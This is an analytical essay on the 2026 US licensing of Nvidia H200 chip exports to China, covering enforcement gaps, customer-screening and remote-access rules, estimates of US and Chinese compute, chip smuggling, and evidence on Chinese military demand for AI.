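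For most of 2026, BIS could not use a rule it had created for this problem. In September 2025 it extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm in which they held a stake of at least 50 percent. Until then, the agency explained, the restrictions did not apply to a firm that BIS had not named, however close its ties to a listed company. The government suspended the change from November 10, 2025, until November 9, 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025). An unlisted subsidiary could still fail the separate test for military users, but officials would first have to find out what it did.

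Kratsios had told the House Science Committee that officials could see who the end users were when they considered a license. Reporting by The New York Times in November raised doubts about how much they saw. As Times of AI's *NYT* (2026) recounts, the newspaper found that the Commerce Department had cleared a 17-month-old company, New Matrix, to assemble H200s into servers. The company's registered address in Beijing was an empty office, and the business park's management had no record of the company. Two of its main owners appeared in the records of companies connected to Wise Road, an investment firm on the Entity List.

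In September, the Times had found that an office of another approved company, Maginfra, appeared to be unused. Neither case proves that anyone diverted chips, and New Matrix's role was to build servers, not to use them. Even the suspended ownership rule might have missed New Matrix, because appearing in the records of related companies is a looser tie than majority ownership by a listed firm. But a visit to New Matrix's registered address would have raised questions that officials should have wanted answered before approving the company. BIS told the Times that it carefully reviewed every application for national security risks.

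### Renting the chips to someone else

Companies can rent time on an H200 over the internet, so the January rule requires know-your-customer (KYC) checks. Nvidia must send BIS a description of how the buyer screens its own customers. It must also list intended remote users that are located in China, Belarus, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or that belong to companies based there, and describe how the buyer will physically protect the chips.

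If a buyer rents out computing power, the conditions also cover what its customers produce. Nvidia must verify that the buyer and its customers will not pass on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, to undisclosed users without permission. They also must not give a barred organization remote access, "directly or indirectly," to anything they trained on the chips.

Many Chinese AI companies would find those promises very hard to keep if they were read literally. Several publish their model weights for anyone to download, so they cannot disclose every user in advance. A public chatbot creates a similar problem, because a soldier can open an account like anyone else. BIS could interpret the conditions more narrowly, but then they would do less to keep the models themselves from the Chinese military.

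The Chinese buyer does most of the checking. Nvidia passes the buyer's account of its procedures and customers to BIS. Finer told the January hearing that the system would depend on buyers' honesty, and he was right about this part of the rule. CNAS called it unrealistic to expect a company such as Alibaba to report customers against the Communist Party's wishes, since Chinese law requires firms to help the military and security services. Mast considered the KYC provisions significant, which is fair as a description of what the rule demands, but he did not explain how American officials would discover that a buyer had left a customer off its list.

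IAPS also pointed out that BIS has little leverage once the chips have arrived. The H200 has no remote "kill-switch." BIS could threaten to stop future sales, but a company that had bought hundreds of thousands of chips in one transaction might not care.

Officials avoided that danger by limiting the size of each approval. In August 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put the maximum at about 100,000 chips per company. Times of AI reported that Baidu, BYD and Tesla's Shanghai operation had not used up their allowances by November. A buyer that still wants the rest of its chips has a reason to comply with the conditions, at least until they arrive. But BIS can withhold them as a penalty only if it learns of a violation.

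### Checking where a chip is

CNAS proposed location verification as a partial remedy. The chip would send enough information for BIS or the exporter to tell roughly where it was and investigate if it moved. Nvidia has developed optional software for this purpose, according to Tom's Hardware. The January rule does not require location verification, but BIS could make it a condition of a license, and a bill called the Chip Security Act would require it by law.

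One way to check a chip's location is to measure how long it takes to answer a message. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, which the chip returns with a digital signature only it can produce. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 2,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometers of the server. Slow equipment can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but a chip can't seem closer than it is because nothing can make the signal travel faster.

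Measuring a signal's travel time to a chip could reveal that a chip licensed for Shanghai had ended up in Russia. It would be much less useful for telling a company's data center from a military one in the same city, where the difference in travel time is tiny. Precise measurements would also require trusted servers near the chips, and the Chinese government might not allow the United States to rely on servers in China. An owner could disconnect the chip or refuse to run the software. If a chip didn't respond, officials would have a reason to investigate, but they would still need access to the site.

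CNAS acknowledged that location checks do almost nothing about remote access. A chip can stay in the approved building while a barred organization uses it from elsewhere.

### Chinese-owned data centers abroad

An exporter that wants to supply a Chinese company's data center in another country still faces a presumption of denial. Like Kratsios, McGuire thought this restriction benefited American cloud companies, but he also pointed out that it ensures the H200s go to China itself, where companies can use them for training and other sensitive work.

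The government had left some doubt about whether it was enforcing the underlying license requirement. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of worldwide chip controls from the last days of the Biden administration. This created an opening for sales to Chinese companies' foreign sites, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. The department closed that opening with new guidance on May 31, 2026. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the guidance confirmed a 2023 license requirement, which applies wherever the Chinese-owned company is located. NTD reported that it was unclear how many chips had been shipped in the meantime, and that data centers could keep using them.

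James reported in August that most of each Chinese buyer's American-licensed H200s had to stay outside the mainland. A buyer could satisfy both this requirement and the January rule by keeping its chips in Hong Kong, which the United States treats as part of China for export control purposes. In early November, Times of AI cited a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong.

Chinese companies could also rent chips in someone else's foreign data center. The January rule addressed renting only for the chips it covered. On November 19, 2026, BIS put a broader rule into effect. An exporter now needs a license for advanced chips if it knows that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is a combined TPP of 12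 million, or about 758 H200s. Data centers already above it have 90 days to obtain a license. This rule relies less on Chinese buyers, since the company that owns the data center is often in a country where American officials can expect more cooperation.

### Whether BIS can do the work

Finer also expected the January rule to create a lot of work for the Commerce Department. BIS forecast only about 100 more license applications a year and estimated that they would take exporters 28.3 extra hours in total, or 17 minutes per application. That is hard to believe for an application that has to cover factory capacity, the buyer's security and its remote customers. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* warned exporters that merely collecting the necessary information would be costly. Officials then have to judge whether the information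 in each application is credible.

They had limited means to do so. A week after the rule took effect, *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026) reported that BIS had about 500 employees to oversee exports ranging from aircraft to semiconductors, and that several longtime officials had left during the previous year. IAPS repeated a description of BIS enforcement as running on "Google searches and Microsoft Excel." The agency has since added staff, and told The New York Times that it had hired more than 90 enforcement officers in 2026.

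BIS can punish companies within its reach. In February 2026, Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking machines, agreed to pay about $252 million for shipping equipment to a blacklisted Chinese company through South Korea. The penalty was twice the value of the goods, which is the legal maximum. At that rate, the penalty on a large H200 order would be billions of dollars, so Nvidia has a strong reason not to certify anything it knows to be false.

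The case gives less reason to expect effective enforcement against violations inside China. Applied Materials made the shipments in 2021 and 2022 but was not penalized until 2026. Its offense was also easier to prove, because it had shipped goods without a license that it plainly needed. If a Chinese cloud company secretly rented H200s to a barred customer, BIS would have to discover the arrangement inside China and then show that Nvidia had known about it to penalize Nvidia. Without that proof, BIS could blacklist the Chinese company but could not get the chips back.

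In January, Kessler defended the approval by saying the government would allow sales only "under controlled conditions." In July, he told Congress that just a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). A small number of chips is easier to track, but it does not show that the checks work.

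Because violations are hard to detect once chips are sold, the license review is the government's best chance to stop a bad sale. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

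## Whether the sales erode the American lead in AI

The harm a hasty approval does to the United States depends on how much the chips would help China. Critics worried mainly that Chinese companies would use them to catch up in AI. Their argument has four premises: a shortage of compute is the main thing holding China back, China cannot make enough good chips to end that shortage, licensed H200s would relieve much of it, and Chinese developers with more compute would build models closer to the best American ones.

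### Better chips, more compute or better models

In this debate, a "lead" over a rival country can mean at least three things: better chips, more total compute, or better AI models.

The H200 decision does little to reduce the American lead in chips, because Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin generations stayed off limits to China. Kratsios's description of the H200 as "suboptimal" is fair in this sense. ITIF made the same point in response to Democratic senators who had warned that the sales would "squander America's primary advantage in the AI race."

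But most critics meant the American lead in total compute, which a country can build up with older chips if it gets enough of them. CNAS estimated that the cap allowed about 890,000 H200-equivalents, close to all the computing power OpenAI had worldwide in late 2025. A buyer needs two to four H200s to match one Blackwell B300, and more electricity and space to run them, which makes catching up more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

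The American lead in AI models ultimately matters most, but it is the hardest lead to connect to chip sales, because models depend on people, data and ideas as well as hardware.

### Whether compute is what holds China back

As part of this case, Pottinger listed at the January hearing what a country needs to lead in AI: good engineers, plenty of data, cheap electricity, appealing applications and powerful computers. He conceded that China was making great strides in most of these, but not in computers, and he called its lack of advanced chips "the central bottleneck."

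Pottinger's best evidence came from the Tsinghua conference on January 10, where Lin Junyang of Alibaba rated China's chances low. Tang Jie, chief scientist of the developer Zhipu AI, said there that "the gap may not be narrowing—it might even be widening." Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher and now chief scientist at Tencent, said that "the main bottleneck is production capacity." In Pottinger's account, that includes the equipment and software China needs to make its own chips.

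Pottinger selected these short remarks, and Tang's does not mention chips. Lin and Yao also work for companies that were likely to buy H200s, so they had a reason to stress the shortage. But they were speaking in China, to colleagues who could have contradicted them, and a company gains little by telling its own country that it is behind. According to Pottinger, the Chinese government set aside nearly $70 billion for the chip industry in December 2025, on top of about $145 billion since 2014. That spending is consistent with what Lin and Yao said, but a government that only wanted to be self-sufficient might spend as much.

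ITIF denied that there was a shortage. It wrote that China had about a quarter of the world's data center computing power, compared with 44 percent for the United States, and that years of rapid construction had left China with a surplus. It also cited Huang and Microsoft's head, Satya Nadella, who had both called electricity a bigger constraint than chips.

Later figures suggest that ITIF used the wrong measure. *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering gave similar shares of "global computing capacity," 21 percent for China and 46 percent for the United States. Counts limited to AI chips show a much larger American lead. Epoch AI found in October that the United States had acquired 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022, and 78 percent of what the world added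 in the first half of 2026. It put China at about 10 percent. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) explained in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that Epoch AI worked mainly from customs records, since nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging.

Two other estimates from that autumn are close to Epoch AI's. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a paper for the research group Forethought, estimated that the United States had nine times as much AI compute as China. The writer Dan Wang put the ratio at roughly seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published by the Hoover Institution.

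| Estimate | What it covers | United States | China | American multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF, December 2025 | Data center computing power | 44% | about 25% | 1.8 |
| Wu Hequan, September 2026 | "Global computing capacity" | 46% | 21% | 2.2 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | AI chips, by performance | 72–78% | about 10% | 7–8 |
| Parrack, October 2026 | AI compute | | | 9 |
| Dan Wang, November 2026 | Compute capacity | | | about 7 |

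The first two estimates probably include ordinary servers, which are of little use for training AI models. The last three may share some of the same data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, but they come closer to measuring what the critics were talking about. Epoch AI also found that China had 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number but only 10 percent of their total performance, so the average AI chip in China had about half the performance of the average one elsewhere.

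Pottinger and ITIF agreed that China had built plenty of generating capacity. ITIF treated this as a reason China did not need American chips, but it may help the critics' case. If American companies are short of power and Chinese companies are short of chips, an extra H200 is worth more in China, where the owner can plug it in at once.

### How far behind Huawei is

Pottinger quoted McGuire, who judged at the end of 2025 that Nvidia's best chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and expected a seventeenfold gap by 2027. McGuire took the forecast from Huawei's own product roadmap, so it can't be dismissed as an American underestimate of Huawei's ambitions, but it could prove wrong if either company misses its targets.

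The comparison shows how large the American lead in chips is, but not what China would gain from the H200, because Nvidia's best chips remained barred. CNAS's figures imply that the H200 has only about a third more total processing performance (TPP) than Huawei's main chip, the Ascend 910C. The H200 has other advantages, including software that most AI developers already know, but a Chinese company that could buy as many 910Cs as it wanted would not be five times worse off without the H200. China's larger problem is that it can't make enough chips.

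ITIF thought critics paid too much attention to individual chips. Huawei competes by joining many chips into one large machine, which it calls a supernode. Its CloudMatrix system uses 384 Ascend 910Cs to rival an Nvidia system with 72 Blackwell chips. The Atlas 950, which Huawei planned to release in 2026, was to combine 8,192 chips and deliver 6.7 times the processing power of Nvidia's NVL144.

This counters the claim that Huawei cannot build a competitive machine, but it does little to counter the claim that China cannot make enough chips, because supernodes use so many. The Atlas 950 would need 57 times as many processors as the NVL144, which has 144, to deliver 6.7 times the computing power. Each Huawei processor would therefore contribute only about an eighth as much as each of Nvidia's. McGuire was referring to this difficulty when he wrote that Huawei's strategy of making up for quality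 with quantity was "also failing."

CNAS estimated Chinese output for 2026 by averaging two forecasts. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected a shortage of high-bandwidth memory to limit Huawei to 300,000 910Cs. Bloomberg expected 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 of a newer chip, the 910D. CNAS converted both forecasts into H200-equivalents, assuming a 910D would match an H100, and arrived at an average of 390,000.

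CNAS acknowledged that that figure is uncertain. The two forecasts, both for Huawei alone, are far apart, at roughly 230,000 and 550,000 H200-equivalents. CNAS used SemiAnalysis's number for the whole country because it assumed that Huawei would take all the available memory. If other Chinese designers got some of it, the Bloomberg number would be too low. CNAS also warned that output could be much higher if China solved its memory problem.

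A full count for 2026 won't be possible until the end of the year, but there are signs that Huawei has not made up much ground. One of its showpieces is a data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, that runs on Ascend chips. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier (2026) estimated that the site has 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world. China's total output can't be determined from one site, and Chinese companies may prefer to spread their chips across many sites. But if Huawei were producing far more than CNAS expected, one might expect it to have built a larger data center.

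### What 890,000 H200s would add

If China bought everything that CNAS thought the cap allowed, its supply of new compute for the year would be:

390,000 + 890,000 = 1,280,000 H200-equivalents

1,280,000 ÷ 390,000 ≈ 3.3

China would have about 3.3 times as much new compute as its own factories could provide. McGuire got a similar result with a cap of one million H200s, which he said would raise the AI compute installed in China in 2026 by 250 percent, to 3.5 times the domestic amount. That implies Chinese output of 400,000 H200-equivalents, almost the same as CNAS's figure.

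The result depends heavily on which forecast of Huawei's output is right.

| Forecast of Chinese output in 2026 | H200-equivalents | With 890,000 more | Multiple of domestic output |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | about 230,000 | 1.12 million | 4.9 |
| CNAS's average | 390,000 | 1.28 million | 3.3 |
| Bloomberg | about 550,000 | 1.44 million | 2.6 |

Even the lowest multiple is large, so the premise that licensed sales could add a great deal is sound. But the multiples compare the sales with only one year's production. China already had other compute, including H800s and H20s it had bought lawfully, so its total compute would grow by a much smaller multiple. The multiples also assume that Nvidia sells as many chips as the rule allows, and Chinese companies might receive fewer.

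### Whether more compute would bring better models

CNAS wrote that 890,000 H200s would be enough to train models as good as the best American ones of the time, or better. This would be true only if someone in China could use the chips together. McGuire pointed out that a million H200s would be enough for the largest AI data center in the world. But each company is limited to about 100,000 chips, less than a quarter of the capacity of the largest data center that existed when CNAS made its estimate. Several companies would gain, but they would have to pool their chips to build the data center McGuire described.

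Parrack argued that as AI improves, developers can increasingly use it to do AI research, so a country with more compute can run more AI researchers and more experiments at the same time. It can also put more AI workers into the economy and, if necessary, the armed forces. On this view, a compute advantage matters more every year, and giving some of it away becomes more harmful. Parrack was arguing that the United States had a large enough compute advantage to slow AI development for safety, and was not discussing the H200, but the argument supports the critics' concern about timing.

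The actual gap in models suggests a weaker connection between compute and model capability. Wang put American laboratories six to nine months ahead of their Chinese rivals in November 2026. China has a seventh of America's compute. If American compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year, in line with the world total, it was at that level about 20 months ago. China would therefore be about 20 months behind in compute but only six to nine months behind in models.

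Chinese developers have evidently gotten more out of limited computing power, and they can learn from what American companies release, so tripling China's supply of new chips would not necessarily close the gap. AI computing power doubles worldwide about every seven months, so doubling China's total would advance its computing power by roughly seven months. If models advance in the same proportion to computing power as before, that might advance China's models by two or three months.

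This calculation is crude because it assumes a steady relationship between compute and models, which Parrack's argument gives reason to doubt, and ignores how the chips are divided between companies. Wang's estimate of six to nine months is also an informed judgment, not a measurement. But two or three months would be a meaningful share of a lead that small. The critics' last premise is plausible if they claim only that the gap would narrow. The stronger prediction, that the H200 would let China overtake the United States, has much less support.

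### Whether American growth makes the sales unimportant

CNAS raised a serious objection to its own case. American compute had been roughly tripling every year, while the rule allowed China a more or less fixed number of chips. If both continued, the American lead would widen despite the sales. CNAS thought this would "mitigate but not eliminate" the harm.

A simple example shows why both parts of that statement can be true. Suppose America has nine units of compute and China has one, each country triples its own compute every year, and China buys one more unit just once.

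| | At the sale | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| American compute | 9 | 27 | 81 |
| Chinese compute without the sale | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Chinese compute with the sale | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| American multiple without the sale | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| American multiple with the sale | 4.5 | 6.8 | 8.1 |

The sale halves the American multiple at first, but most of the effect disappears within two years. The lead grows every year after the sale but is always smaller than it would have been without it, so defenders and critics can each cite a true comparison. They still disagree about how much the first year or two matter. Pottinger called this "a pivotal moment" in AI's development. Someone who expects AI to transform research within a couple of years has more reason to worry about a temporary Chinese gain than someone who expects slower change.

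AI computing capacity is growing quickly, but the growth may be slowing. Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total AI compute had grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. His colleague Josh You looked only at newly sold chips in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* and found that their combined computing power had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that lower rate, growth in the total will eventually slow to match it, and American growth will take longer to dilute a sale of fixed size.

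The quantity might not stay fixed, either. McGuire calculated that if the government applied the same 50 percent formula to Blackwell chips in 2027, China could buy 2.5 million GB300s, which would increase the compute it installed that year by more than 1,000 percent. The January rule does not permit this, but McGuire was concerned about the precedent, since an argument for selling last generation's chips can be made again every time Nvidia releases a new generation.

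So far, the evidence supports those who expected the lead to grow. America's share of newly added AI compute rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, compared with 72 percent for the whole period since 2022. These figures fit Tang's suggestion in January that the gap might be widening. Wang's estimate alone cannot show whether the gap in models widened or narrowed during the year. The compute figures also don't prove that H200 sales are harmless, because hardly any of the chips had arrived by mid-2026.

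### Smuggled chips

Another objection is that China gets American chips anyway. If so, refusing licenses would cost Nvidia sales without depriving China of much compute.

Proven smuggling cases are small compared with the cap. In the case prosecutors announced on December 8, 2025, the Justice Department valued the H100s and H200s involved at $160 million or more. At around $30,000 a chip, that is about 5,000 chips, or less than 1 percent of what CNAS thought Nvidia could sell lawfully. In February, Huizenga repeated an allegation that DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips. That would matter more for the lead in models, but the allegation came from a news report, not a court.

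Other estimates are much larger. In *No Red Flags*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimated that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China. An H200 with its share of the server and cooling draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so that would be enough electricity for about a million of them. Part of the evidence is a gap in trade statistics. The value of Taiwanese servers that China reported importing was 75 times what Taiwan reported sending there. Nanos and colleagues attributed the gap to servers that traveled through other countries, because China records where goods were made while Taiwan records where it first ships them.

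Not all of those servers are necessarily illegal, because the trade category includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China. Nanos and colleagues inferred that many contained AI chips because those arriving from Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000, far too much for an ordinary server. They estimated the value of the servers with AI chips at about $11 billion or more in 2026.

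The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, has attracted the most attention. American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, though no court has found that it broke the law. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. A report published alongside The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* linked Megaspeed's former head, Alice Huang, to more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China. Scrutiny of Jensen Huang's ties to her preceded his resignation as Nvidia's chief executive in November, but he had returned by early December.

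If the larger estimates are roughly right, they weaken the claim that licensed sales would more than triple China's supply. A server with eight Blackwell chips costs around $400,000, so $11 billion would buy about 220,000 chips, or 500,000 H200-equivalents. Added to CNAS's 390,000, those would give China 890,000 before any licensed sales. Licensed sales of another 890,000 would then double its supply rather than multiply it by 3.3.

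A doubling would still be substantial, and smuggling is a poor substitute for lawful trade. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported that black-market prices for a rack of B300s had surged to $2.8 million. Buyers would be unlikely to pay that if they could easily get all the chips they wanted. The estimates are also a problem for the critics' own picture of the American lead, because a count based on customs records may assign a smuggled chip to the country where it first arrived. China may therefore have more than the 10 percent of AI compute that Epoch AI found.

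### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies can also use chips that never enter China. They have rented computing power in other countries, often in Southeast Asia, and some have bought chips for their own subsidiaries there. McGuire said in May that they had probably acquired Blackwell chips "at scale" through these subsidiaries, according to investingLive (2026). This gave them access to better chips than the H200, but only as long as the host country and the United States allowed it.

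That tolerance ended in November. Downing reported that Nvidia acted first, requiring cloud partners abroad to reserve 51 percent of their capacity for non-Chinese customers. Then, on November 16, the Commerce Department issued its rule on foreign data centers. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. In its statement, the agency said, unusually, that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule.

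Morrison Foerster points out two features that make the license requirement for data centers serving Chinese companies harder to avoid. Data centers that work together as a single system count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the requirement by splitting a service among several sites. The requirement also applies if an operator first uses the chips for other customers and later switches them to Chinese ones.

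Exporters also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the rule describes as having a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters can still receive chips in those five countries if the exporter files monthly reports, and recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). A larger gap, according to Nanos and colleagues, is that Chinese companies can still build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

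The first effects were commercial. By December 5, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Some of this business may only be waiting for licenses, since the deadline for existing data centers is not until February 17, 2027. It is too early to tell how much compute Chinese developers will lose.

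The November rule nevertheless weakens the argument that China will get its compute elsewhere, because the government has begun to close one of the main alternatives. The rule also makes the H200 more valuable to Chinese laboratories, which SemiAnalysis expects to move training into China and use foreign data centers mainly to run finished models. A company that could rent Blackwell chips in Malaysia in January had limited use for an older chip at home. If it can no longer rent them, the H200 may be the best chip it can lawfully train on.

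## Whether the sales strengthen China's military

The January rule bars sales of the chips to military customers, but a Chinese company that trains a model on licensed H200s can sell that model to the People's Liberation Army (PLA) as well as to hospitals and banks. Critics feared that most of the help to the PLA would be indirect in this way. Their argument has three premises: the PLA wants AI for dangerous purposes, it obtains civilian chips and models, and the extra H200s would let it do things it could not already do. There is good public evidence on the first two premises, but much less on what more H200s would change.

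### Military use and military benefit

The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, define the two terms the ban depends on. "Military end use" means building a product into weapons or other controlled military equipment, or using it to develop, produce, operate, maintain or repair such equipment. "Military end user" means a country's armed services, national guard, national police or government intelligence organizations, or anyone else whose work is meant to support a military end use.

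Under these definitions, an army unit is a military end user even if it wants chips for a hospital, and a private company becomes one if it uses the chips to design missiles. An internet company that trains a general-purpose chatbot is not a military end user, even if the PLA later downloads the chatbot. The January rule also forbids buyers to give barred organizations remote access to models trained on the chips. But the military can benefit without any contact with the buyer. If Alibaba buys H200s, for example, it needs fewer Huawei chips, and Huawei can sell the army the chips Alibaba would have bought.

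Pottinger and Moolenaar mostly meant military benefit in this wide sense, so Mast did not answer their argument when he pointed out that the rule excluded military users.

Critics also thought the legal distinction meant little in China because of military-civil fusion. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou 2025) traces the policy to President Hu Jintao, who introduced it in 2007. Earlier reforms had encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods. Under Xi Jinping, fusion is meant to let the PLA draw on commercial technology and to make private firms compete for military contracts. The Chinese government now uses the term less often in public, but its goals seem unchanged.

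The National Intelligence Law of 2017 also requires Chinese organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. CNAS and Moolenaar both cited Chinese law as a reason to distrust civilian buyers. A company that refused a request for help under the law would be taking a serious risk. The law does not show how often the PLA asks for help or what it asks for.

Moolenaar overstated the effect of military-civil fusion when he wrote, in a January 28 letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP, that it "erases the line between civilian and military development." McFaul and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that the reforms had produced mixed results and that newer private firms still faced barriers to military work. The American military also buys AI from commercial laboratories. CNAS noted Pentagon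 contracts worth $800 million with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

### What the PLA wants from AI

Pottinger told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the H200 would help China in ten military fields, from nuclear weapons to space warfare. His testimony did not include evidence for each field, but the PLA's procurement notices provide some.

Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) conducted the largest study, *China's Military AI Wish List*. They collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, translated them with a language model and read a large share of them. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, a shorter article by McFaul and Bresnick, identifies requests that involved American chips or models trained on such chips.

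WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) announced a study of more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, over 540 of which listed a particular chip. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls* cites a New York Times report on what some of the buyers do. NDTV's *Explained* (2025) carried a Reuters review of more than 100 tenders and academic papers.

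| Use on Pottinger's list | Public sign of PLA interest | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Units that simulate nuclear explosions sought Nvidia chips | Tom's Hardware |
| Intelligence and surveillance | Requests for tools to detect American ships and submarines | Probasco and colleagues |
| Cyber warfare | A cyber unit wanted servers that could run a password-cracking program | WireScreen |
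| Autonomous drones and vehicles | A request for a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of unmanned vehicles | McFaul and Bresnick |
| Electronic warfare | Requests for algorithms to identify signals and interfere with them | Probasco and colleagues |
| Precision strikes | A request for software to match intelligence reports to a target's location | Probasco and colleagues |
| Biological weapons | No request for weapons work; a PLA medical university sought eight H200s for medical AI and biosurveillance | NDTV |
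| Command and control | A request for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once | Probasco and colleagues |
| Space warfare | Requests for tools to detect and interfere with satellite signals | Probasco and colleagues |
| Simulations for training and planning | Units that run war games sought Nvidia chips | Tom's Hardware |

Pottinger's list is therefore a fair description of the PLA's ambitions, apart from biological weapons. It is harder to say how far the PLA has gotten. Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether any request had led to a working system. Most requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for prototypes, and none was for a major weapon. But classified projects do not appear in public notices, so these requests may not include the PLA's most important work.

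A request for chips also does not prove that they were delivered. WireScreen's announcement says the PLA was "acquiring" American chips, but The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* describes the same 540 records as cases in which military units and academies sought them. WireScreen itself found failed tenders and supplier shortages.

### Civilian companies that supply the PLA

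To support its claim that commercial AI reaches the Chinese military, CNAS cited the study by McFaul and colleagues, who gathered 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. They looked closely at the 338 organizations that had won at least two contracts. Of these, 243, or 72 percent, were companies that reported no state ownership. CNAS called them "civilian firms."

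These companies won much less of the money. Where the notices gave a price, they received $100.8 million, or about 26 percent of the total, compared with $242.9 million for state-owned companies and $43.4 million for universities and research institutes.

The label "civilian" is also questionable for some of these companies. The one with the most contracts, iFlytek Digital, has close ties to iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that the United States blacklisted in 2019 and that has supplied Chinese surveillance programs. McFaul and colleagues warn that many of the 243 almost certainly have informal or hidden links to the state. Another leading contract winner, PIESAT, makes satellite systems. It is unlikely to order 100,000 H200s, so we can learn little from the study about how often the big internet companies work for the PLA.

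Vetting buyers is difficult. Most of the private suppliers were not under American sanctions, so an official who checked their names against a blacklist would have found nothing. Nvidia's partners raise a similar problem. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* found that at least 23 of the more than 120 Chinese companies on Nvidia's list of partners had won bids since 2022 to supply blacklisted organizations with military ties. Some of those tenders specified Nvidia chips, but the records did not show that every deal included them.

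### DeepSeek

The best evidence that the PLA uses commercial AI models concerns DeepSeek. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) identifies dozens of PLA procurement documents from a six-month period that explicitly asked for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Private companies won most of the contracts. Moolenaar cited this research in his January 28 letter, which mentions military hospitals and defense mobilization offices among the users.

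McFaul and Bresnick found more directly military examples. In March 2025, a military unit in Anhui Province asked for a cyber training system that would connect to DeepSeek and be capable of "intelligent attack." That August, another unit asked for a DeepSeek-based system for tasks that included translation, flight path analysis and image comparison.

According to Nvidia documents quoted in Moolenaar's letter, training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia's H800 chips. As the critics claim, American hardware has therefore helped produce the kind of model that Chinese military units now ask for.

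Moolenaar also concluded that DeepSeek's "true nature" had become clear only after Nvidia helped it. The procurement records don't establish that. DeepSeek publishes its model weights, so a military contractor can download them without the company's help or knowledge. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* judges that the PLA very likely uses models from Meta and OpenAI too, which does not make either company a Chinese military supplier. If DeepSeek was an ordinary laboratory, that would be worse for the January rule, because it would mean that even honest, well-vetted buyers can end up helping the PLA.

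The PLA can also run DeepSeek's models without American chips. One of its largest DeepSeek contractors, Shanxi 100 Trust, builds its systems mainly on Huawei processors and advertises that their core components are Chinese.

### Tencent and the Pentagon's list

Congress requires the Pentagon to publish a list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. The Pentagon added Tencent in January 2025 (Zhou, 2025, *US adds Tencent, CATL to list of Chinese firms said to help*). By June 2026 the list had 188 names, including Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD (Stan, 2026, *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies*).

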